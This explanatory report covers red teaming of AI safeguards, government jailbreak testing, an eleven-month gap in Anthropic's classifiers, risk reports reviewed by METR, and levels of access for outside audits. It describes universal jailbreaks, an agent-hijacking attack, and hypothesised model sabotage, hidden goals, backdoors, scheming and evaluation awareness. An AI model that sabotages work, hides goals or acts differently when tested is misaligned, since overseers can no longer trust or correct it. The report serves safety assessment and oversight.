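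Automation lets a red team test more, but the paper stresses that people remain essential. Microsoft released PyRIT, an open-source program that generates variations on a prompt, runs attacks and scores the answers, and its red team moved from fully manual testing to testing supported by PyRIT. A language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where the team has called in specialists. People are also needed to recognize what a reply would mean in another culture or to someone in distress. When the team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, safety training given only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. It is still unclear whether it would carry over to languages with much less training data. Reading disturbing output all day also affects the testers, and the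 paper recommends that employers let them step away and support their mental health.

Harmful content is common but hard to measure. Testers cannot tell from one harmful reply how often the model would give it, why it did, or which other prompts would have the same effect, and people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful. A conventional security flaw is usually easier to reproduce, explain and rank.

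The last lesson is that securing AI systems will never be complete. Microsoft's team therefore aims to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Repeated rounds of attack and repair raise that cost, and laws that punish attackers or require good security practice can raise it too. The team suggests that having red teamers and defenders work together continuously may be more effective than a single round of red teaming.

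These lessons come from long experience but not controlled comparisons. The paper does not report how many weaknesses were found or how many repairs lasted, so readers cannot check, for example, how much PyRIT improved the results. The advice on scope is the easiest to adopt because it rests on examples that other teams can examine.

### Why a red team cannot report a failure rate

Every model tested on a benchmark attempts the same fixed set of tasks, and the share it fails gives an estimate of how often it would fail on similar tasks. Red teamers instead choose each attempt based on earlier ones and concentrate on whatever looks weak.

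Suppose one team makes 400 different attempts on a chatbot and only the last succeeds, a success rate of 0.25%. A second team hears about the successful attack, uses it 100 times and succeeds 90 times, a rate of 90%. Both rates are correct, but neither predicts how often the chatbot will misbehave in public, which depends on what people try and how widely the attack spreads.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in the product. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's testers first thought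 that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they found a way past the protections, and the complete attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The 50% figure applies to one attack on one version of the product. If CAISI had stopped a little earlier, it would have reported two apparently harmless flaws and no working attack, although the product would have been just as vulnerable.

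Testers can measure how often a model produces a given output once they have fixed the prompt. Microsoft's team sent each prompt to the image generator 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. This gives a usable rate for those prompts, and findings like this can become the basis of a new benchmark.

Safeguards are better judged by how much work it takes to get past them than by whether anyone can. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break their safeguards for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a yes-or-no test would have given both models the same result and hidden a large improvement. Effort is still an imperfect measure because it depends on the testers' skill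 and access. If the testers became more skilled between the two tests, for example, the 40-fold figure would understate how much stronger the safeguards had become.

Without details like these, a developer's statement that it has red-teamed a model means very little. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the research literature and recent industry cases and found significant uncertainty about what red teaming covers. They accept that it can be valuable, but argue that offering it as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater". Their criticism applies much less to a report that states the scope, the assumed attacker, the effort and the fixes.

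### Repairs after the government institutes' tests

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy documents and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. The testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again.

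The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's software, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content. Some faults lay in how OpenAI had configured the product, which let malicious content get in or out without triggering moderation, however good the classifiers were. OpenAI therefore found the tests of the complete product especially useful.

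By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably have been banned first. That is plausible, but OpenAI had switched off account bans to let the testers work faster. The tests therefore did not show how reliably OpenAI would act on such flags.

Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are meant to spot and stop jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but one universal jailbreak revealed a more general problem, so the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the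 whole class of attacks.

Anthropic advises other developers to give trusted testers versions of a model that range from unprotected to fully protected, along with documentation and live classifier scores. Testers can then develop an attack on the unprotected model and refine it as the defences increase. The company also values long collaborations, with daily contact at critical times, because testers who know a system well find more complex faults. It treats public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a weakness, as a complement that brings in many varied reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August risk report, quotes a goal of making internal red teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined.

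These accounts come from the companies that made the repairs, and both have an interest in showing that the system works. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, does credit the tests with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details.

The results from 2026 are less reassuring. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its strongest set of safeguards to date. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's specialists still found a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards, which also worked in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the specialists needed six hours to develop it. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

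Six hours of expert work is not much for a group that already employs experts. Most people could not repeat it, but they might not need to if someone else published the result. The finding is compatible with the 40-fold improvement, since safeguards differ between models and kinds of request. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and that OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks reported.

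Anthropic describes breaking the cyber safeguards of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", based on internal and external red teaming. To compare that with the GPT-5.5 result, a reader would need to know how many hours the red teamers spent and what access they had.

### Checking that a safeguard is running

A red team can test a safeguard thoroughly and still miss that it is switched off elsewhere. This happened at Anthropic, which disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its classifiers against biological weapons had left one large group of users uncovered for eleven months.

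The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with bioweapons classifiers in May 2025, but did not run the classifiers on its human feedback platforms until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access during that time and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less demanding of the two kinds of threat actor Anthropic considers. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off the blocking and logging of flagged messages. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, gives matching figures.

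During part of this period, government red teamers were attacking Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic was fixing the weaknesses they found. Those fixes did not protect traffic that never reached a classifier. Nobody could have noticed the problem from the logs either, because logging was off, and a platform without logs looks the same as one where nobody asks anything dangerous.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming, leaving 62. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world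 risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is reasonably good evidence that nothing serious happened, but it depends on how reliably Sonnet 5 recognises harmful requests, because staff could read only a tiny fraction of the exchanges. The shortness of the conversations is weaker evidence. There were roughly 2,700 exchanges per person, so a contractor with bad intentions could have returned to the subject many times.

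Anthropic's February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". It added that the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

A developer can look for such gaps without any skill in attacking models. It can list every route by which people or programs reach a model, including those for contractors and staff, and send a harmless test message that the classifier should block through each one. Each test should produce a block and a log entry. It is as important to repeat the tests after every change of settings as to run them before launch, because a new exemption can undo a safeguard that passed every earlier test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, also from August, describes related work on controls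 to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intends.

Anthropic said it disclosed the gap partly so that other developers would check their own systems for the same fault. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

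## Judging overall risk and having outsiders review the judgement

Anthropic changed its risk rating because the classifier gap showed that its earlier argument had left out a large group of users. No test score had changed. A rating such as "very low" is the conclusion of an argument, and test results are only some of the premises, so a reviewer can accept every score in a risk report and still reject the conclusion. A reviewer can also agree with the conclusion but find the evidence insufficient, as METR did when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

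### How the argument runs

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for obligations it expected to have later. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 and the company's other models of that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. They avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk they believed existed, not claiming to have met a level fixed in advance. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy now calls for a risk report every three to six months and commits the company to "work towards a practice of" having outsiders review these reports publicly.

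The report on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, is a good example of the reasoning. It deals with sabotage, by which Anthropic means autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* explains, Anthropic listed eight pathways to such a catastrophe. In one, the model does poor safety research on purpose. In others it corrupts the training data of its successors or distorts decisions inside a government. For each pathway, Anthropic named the factors that make harm less likely and estimated their strength. It also made four claims that bear on all eight:

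1. A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
2. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, which included simulated scenarios and outside tests, found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
4. The model's limits in concealed reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult while Anthropic's security and monitoring are in place.

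The second claim is only as strong as the third, because a model that could hide its goals would also have produced a clean assessment. The fourth covers the case where the others are wrong.

To see how such claims combine, suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 20% chance that the assessment misses them, and a 20% chance that the safeguards then fail. Multiplying the three gives a 0.8% chance of harm. But the last two figures must apply to the case where the earlier protections have failed, and a model that can fool an assessment is probably also better than most at getting past safeguards. If both figures are really 60%, the chance of harm is 7.2%, nine times as high. Anthropic did not calculate its rating this way, but anyone who relies on several protections has to ask whether one weakness could defeat them all.

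METR found such a weakness in the third claim. It expected models to recognise simulated scenarios as artificial, which makes good behaviour in them less informative. Anthropic had pointed out that it generated many of the scenarios fresh for each run, but METR did not think this solved the problem. It wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model recognised a test and whether that changed its behaviour. METR rated itself "uncertain" about the claim.

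An argument can also fail because it leaves out a path to harm, as Anthropic's February risk report left out the contractor platforms. METR raised a similar concern about Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage research at a rival company. METR thought this judgement depended on no other major developer using a Claude model at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. It wanted Anthropic to state that assumption, so that everyone would know to revisit the rating if it stopped being true.

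Sometimes the evidence and the list of pathways are both sound, but an assumption connecting them is unsupported. Anthropic had a reassuring result about concealed reasoning in mathematics, and expected it to hold more widely because mathematics should be among the subjects where such reasoning helps most. METR doubted that assumption, and without it the result provides little evidence about other subjects.

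### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered several dangers, including that a model might automate research and development in some field and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, because it could not easily be made to do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. AI research was the field Anthropic understood best, and the company used it as an early proxy for the others. It therefore concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

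The first step needed evidence about the model's abilities, but Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Its central question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the harness and tools. A survey was sensible to try because people who work with a model may notice strengths and weaknesses that a saturated test cannot measure.

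Eleven of the sixteen participants chose "unlikely", three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

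That was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said the threshold had not been met. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted a missing answer as a no. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says an accurate summary would have stated that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer.

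Anthropic could correct the count by changing a sentence. The answer options were a worse problem, because the most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. METR pointed out that, from these answers alone, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, which is far too wide a range to support a judgement of "very low". Surveying more people would not have narrowed it. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

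METR also thought the survey might have steered people towards reassuring answers. Its title named ASL-4, one of the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's policy, and its introduction said that employees' answers would help rule that level in or out. The table with the central question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The follow-up may also have made the results more reassuring, because Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk. If one of the other eleven had misread the question and answered too reassuringly, nobody would have found out. METR rated the framing, the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues.

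METR was more concerned about whether employees can judge such a question at all. It had earlier run a randomized trial of AI's effect on software developers' productivity, which left it sceptical that people accurately estimate AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could say how much better the model might do with more elicitation.

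Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic gave no reasons for expecting AI research to be automated before dangerous work in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this prediction was probably right, but wanted to see evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in each field.

Anthropic had also considered only full automation. METR replied that models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Even without full automation, AI progress could then become much faster and bring many of the same dangers. By the time of METR's October study, Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Yet Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, summarising the findings in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that AI could not yet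 make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The pathway that the February argument left out was therefore worth worrying about within months.

### Why METR still agreed

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the risk report alone. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR found this helpful, but not enough without the other evidence.

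This was a reasonable way to judge Opus 4.6, but it would not have worked before release, when there is no public record to consult. METR also relied on this kind of evidence in its March review of the sabotage report, when the model had been public for only a few weeks. METR says that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some of the faults as critical, meaning serious enough to make it reject the main conclusion. A developer that wants outside agreement before launch would need stronger evidence than Anthropic produced here.

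The review also took a long time. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the argument nor the review covered.

METR grades each major claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and how far METR itself agrees, so it could agree with the conclusion while rejecting the evidence. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was uncertain whether that was enough to call the risk low. It agreed on other grounds that the risk was very low. A single overall grade would have recorded that agreement without showing that METR did not accept one step of the argument.

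### Publishing the review before and after corrections

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original assessed the risk report as it stood, and the updated version accounted for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The updated version dropped two objections, one about the miscounted answer and one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest" when it described the improvements in the survey question, an omission that slightly overstated the result.

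METR's original summary reports a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, while the updated version reports none. If METR had published only the updated version, readers would have seen a corrected risk report and a review that raised no issue with its presentation. They would not have learned that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its own favour. METR recommends that readers use the original summary.

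Comparing METR's original and updated versions shows which objections Anthropic could meet by rewording its risk report and which it could not. The complaint about the answer options appears in both, because editing the report could not change what employees had been asked. But METR wrote the updated version before Anthropic had made the corrections, so it reflects the changes METR expected. METR promised another update if the published changes affected its opinion.

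METR had done much the same in March. It reviewed a draft of the sabotage report dated 11 February and a revision dated 3 March, and listed every objection that the revision had resolved: two significant ones, six minor ones and one that the two sides had mostly settled in private. In one case, Anthropic had argued mainly from the absence of bad incentives in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. METR objected that dangerous goals could also arise in other stages. A developer writing its first risk report could use the list to check its draft.

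### Reviews from October 2025 to November 2026

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first.

| Published | Subject | What METR could use | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions, other materials | Agreed on the level of risk, doubted some arguments and evidence |
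| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that risk was very low but not negligible, found several supporting claims weak |
| 8 May 2026 | Automated research, Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Private supplement, correspondence | Agreed that risk was very low, found the evidence inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Questioned the method, agreed that risk was low |
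| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August risk report | Private version of the report, extensive internal data | Agreed that risk was low, thought the early warning threshold might have been crossed |

The verdict for 20 October follows thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Anthropic's August report is more open about some of the problems METR had raised. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. It also states as a separate claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, which invites reviewers to look for missing pathways. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept "low" for automated research, but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

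That last problem has persisted. The sabotage report and the February risk report both relied on the survey of sixteen employees because the tests no longer showed where the model's abilities ended. In March METR called for more rigorous tests to rule out dangerous capabilities, which it thought could still be built. By August Anthropic still had no good replacement for the saturated tests.

Access improved, but unevenly. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as "relatively lightweight", and METR had less information about misalignment than in March. This matters because Anthropic's private answers had changed METR's mind several times in the March review. For example, METR initially had a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks encouraged models to seek power. It downgraded the concern to minor after Anthropic explained how it had scanned the tasks and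 what its staff had checked by hand. Reviewers who see only the finished report cannot resolve such doubts, so they may object to things Anthropic has already dealt with and miss others that it left out.

The terms of publication also improved. In March and May, Anthropic could have vetoed the reviews, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic still had a veto over the October review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. For the November review, METR says Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed.

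METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk all five times. This may be because the risk really was low, or because reviewers who start from a company's own argument tend to end up near its conclusion. The reviews are not enough to tell which, but in the one where it had the deepest access, METR questioned one of Anthropic's findings as well as the evidence, judging that the models might have crossed the warning threshold. The models were also more capable by then, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to access.

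### Advice on method before a release

Outsiders can also review an experiment while the developer still has time to change it. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR and others to review its gpt-oss retraining experiment this way. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and records of a trial run on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI then retrained gpt-oss-120b with their recommendations in mind.

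OpenAI kept the scope narrow. It wanted recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve elicitation or add evaluations, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR counts the results as follows:

| Category | Recommended | Adopted | Urgent ones adopted |
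|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | none made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI's own count is nine. The difference is probably the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR considers only partly addressed.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures in biology. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on it could decide whether OpenAI treated the model as "High" risk. METR asked for extra checks, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of the test after finding that the earlier version had overestimated their performance. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on material closer to the test, so that a low score would be less likely to reflect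 poor preparation.

OpenAI adopted most of the advice on elicitation but only a third of the proposed evaluations. With so little time, it is easier to improve an experiment than to add a new one. Developers who want outsiders to influence which tests they run will need to ask them earlier.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI first replied that it makes these decisions through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

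As a result, METR could check that the experimenters tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities, but not whether OpenAI drew the right conclusion from the scores. An outsider also cannot confirm that a threshold stayed the same after the results came in. As a compromise, METR proposed that developers could update their thresholds if they showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

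OpenAI had to approve the summary. METR did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because the company considers drafts confidential. The comparison concerned the missing criteria, so readers cannot trace how OpenAI's account of those criteria changed, though they can with Anthropic's survey.

### What other developers could adopt

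Another developer could adopt much of this with little effort. It could number the main claims in its risk report, state what each one is based on, and list the assumptions whose failure would require a new assessment. Reviewers could then grade the claims one by one. The developer should also decide in advance what result would change its conclusion. METR complained in March that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would point to dangerous goals, so it was unclear which findings from the alignment assessment would have counted against the company's view.

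METR also recommended setting aside some alignment tests that nobody is allowed to use to improve a model. One reason comes from results its reviewers considered for Opus 4.6. The model did not change its behaviour strategically when given the original prompts from a well-known study, but did when they were paraphrased, which suggests that training had fitted it to the published wording.

A developer that surveys its staff should word the questions neutrally, let respondents answer in percentages, and report how long each person had used the model. If it follows up on answers, it should follow up on some of the reassuring ones too. It should also let reviewers publish their original objections alongside its corrections.

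Outside reviewers still have to take some things on trust. METR admits that it saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, so it could not check whether there was strong pressure, though it had no reason to suspect it. It learned of the missing answer because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic also told METR that one of its published sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the other experiments.

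Readers of a review also have to trust the reviewer, particularly after redactions. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions to the October study made METR's work harder for others to check. For its industry-wide Frontier Risk Report, METR relied less on company arguments by doing the assessment itself, though it still needed the companies to take part. A reviewer with less access could at least choose a few important statements and ask for the records behind them. For the survey, that would have meant reading sixteen sets of answers and five follow-up conversations.

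## What access and independence outside assessors need

The conclusions an outside assessor can draw depend on what the developer lets them see, for how long and on what terms. Readers of an assessment need to know these conditions too, so they can judge whether an assessor who found no problem had enough access to find one.

### What each kind of access shows

A tester who uses a released model through its public interface learns what ordinary users can get from it. The safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and limits on the number of requests may leave the tester too few answers for reliable statistics. Any dangerous capability the tester finds is already available to the public. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as no access before deployment. It divides the access a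 developer can give before deployment into black-box, grey-box and white-box.

With black-box access, an assessor can prompt the unreleased model and read its answers, but can't see its inner workings. Developers can make this testing much more informative by providing a helpful-only version with the filters switched off, which lets the assessor estimate the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. Access to reasoning traces also helps the assessor distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that refused or held back. No assessor can try every prompt, so how much weight a clean result deserves depends heavily on the assessor's skill at elicitation. Black-box tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

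Grey-box access opens part of the model to the assessor. They may train it further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses, or see the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Seeing those probabilities can greatly reduce the sampling needed. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An assessor who collects 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 answers to raise the chance to 95%. An assessor who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for wording the assessor thought of beforehand, so it does not replace sampling.

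White-box access lets the assessor inspect and change the model's internal states, and so look for signs of deception there as well as in what the model writes. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need this access because models may recognise tests and behave differently in them. The argument is sound, but the evidence that white-box methods find what other tests miss comes from open models. As of January, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model.

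An assessor who has only the model does not know how the company trained it or what the company's own tests found, so assessors also need documents from the company. These can contain very little detail. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement reveals almost nothing confidential, but the assessor cannot check it. Full transcripts of the internal tests would show whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. They may also contain hazardous details, such as information about specific pathogens, so developers have some reason to hesitate to share them.

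To learn whether a safeguard works, an assessor needs to question the staff who run it and test it in operation, because documents describe only how it is supposed to work. In early 2026, an assessor could have read everything about Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers and judged them well designed without finding out that they were switched off on the contractors' platforms.

### Access levels and testing times

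Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels. They base these on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means.

- Level 1 gives black-box access, including helpful-only versions and reasoning traces, with basic information about training and internal tests. It supports no more than basic assurance, and suits minor updates and low-risk models.
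- Level 2 adds extra training on the assessor's own data, token probabilities, the scores that safety filters give, and a detailed account of the company's test methods. It suits a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.
- Level 3 adds white-box access, a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports. It suits cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

The first two levels call for at least 20 business days, the period that the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations, and the third for more. Known testing times are much shorter:

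| Model | Outside assessor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not named | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research, UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Ten business days |
| Astra | SecureBio | Four business days |

These four models come from only two companies, so they are weak evidence of the industry's average. Still, none of these assessments had enough time to meet even Level 1, however good the access was otherwise. With three weeks or less, assessors mostly have to reuse existing tests rather than design new ones for the model, and they often cannot repeat a test that went wrong.

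A longer testing period also has a drawback. The developer may keep changing the model, so after 20 business days the assessors may have tested a rather different version from the one the public gets. Developers can partly make up for a short period by giving assessors token probabilities, which yield more precise results from fewer samples. Extra documents help less, since assessors with four days have no time to read them.

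### How much confidence an audit can give

Readers cannot judge how far to trust a conclusion from the assessor's access alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate what an audit could find and what it would probably miss. The paper describes its cost estimates as having "very high uncertainty".

| Assurance level | Time and access | Could find | Could miss | Estimated cost |
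|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, several model versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems, differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, partial view of model internals, safety documents, staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas nobody sampled, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
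| 3, high | Several years, white-box access, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several independent teams, tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Evasion that no one had anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

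Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level for frontier developers in general and, as a near-term goal, the moderate level for the most advanced ones. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. The very high level draws on arms control, and they think governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The numbers on this scale do not match the access levels. An audit at the limited assurance level includes token scores that require Level 2 access in the access taxonomy. A developer that announces a "level 1" assessment therefore has to say which scale it means.

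The paper's most useful idea may be the "abstraction error", in which an audit's conclusion is correct for the part examined but wrong for the company as a whole. Auditors can make this error in four ways. They may check the flagship product while a riskier version runs elsewhere, or check settings that the company later changes. They may find each component safe but miss what the components do together. Or they may find the product well protected when thieves could still reach the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic's contractor platforms are close to the first case.

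Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out such audits. They therefore have an interest in more auditing, which may have influenced their recommendations. The table is less likely to reflect that interest, because it shows how much a $600,000 audit could miss.

### What developers ask outsiders to do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) approaches the subject from the developers' side and gives outside assessors three possible functions.

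Outside assessors can confirm the developer's own work. This may mean rerunning its tests, which requires a nearly identical model and complete instructions, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum concedes that this is often hard to arrange. Assessors can also review the test design, which requires documents and expertise but no access to the model, and works best before the tests begin. METR's advice on the gpt-oss experiment was mostly this kind of review. Or they can examine the whole argument from evidence to conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports.

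Outside assessors can test robustness by applying their own methods to see whether the developer's conclusion holds up. METR does this with its time-horizon measurements, and UK AISI does it with its attacks on safeguards. This testing usually requires more hands-on access, and the assessors must persuade the company that they can keep a less protected model secure.

Finally, outside assessors can add expertise or labor to the developer's own team. A biosecurity specialist, for example, might design a test that the company then uses internally. The Forum says this work is not mainly meant to evaluate the developer's safety claims. The "external experts" mentioned in a system card may therefore have helped the company with its assessment rather than checked it.

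The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, and that a model close to one might also need robustness testing. This approach saves scarce expertise, but the distance to the threshold is usually the developer's own estimate. A developer that underestimates how close its model is would ask for too little scrutiny, which would make it less likely to discover the mistake. An outsider could check the estimate before the developer decides how much further assessment to request.

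The Forum and Brundage and colleagues also disagree about how much to reveal to assessors. The Forum wants them to receive the minimum information necessary. It regards their work as a complement to internal safety processes and would let sufficiently independent company staff do some of the open-ended testing. Brundage and colleagues want an audit that would satisfy people who distrust the company, which may require far more information than helping a developer improve its tests.

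### Assessing a model before it is finished

Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. It proposes training-run assessments, in which outsiders examine versions of the model saved during training, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

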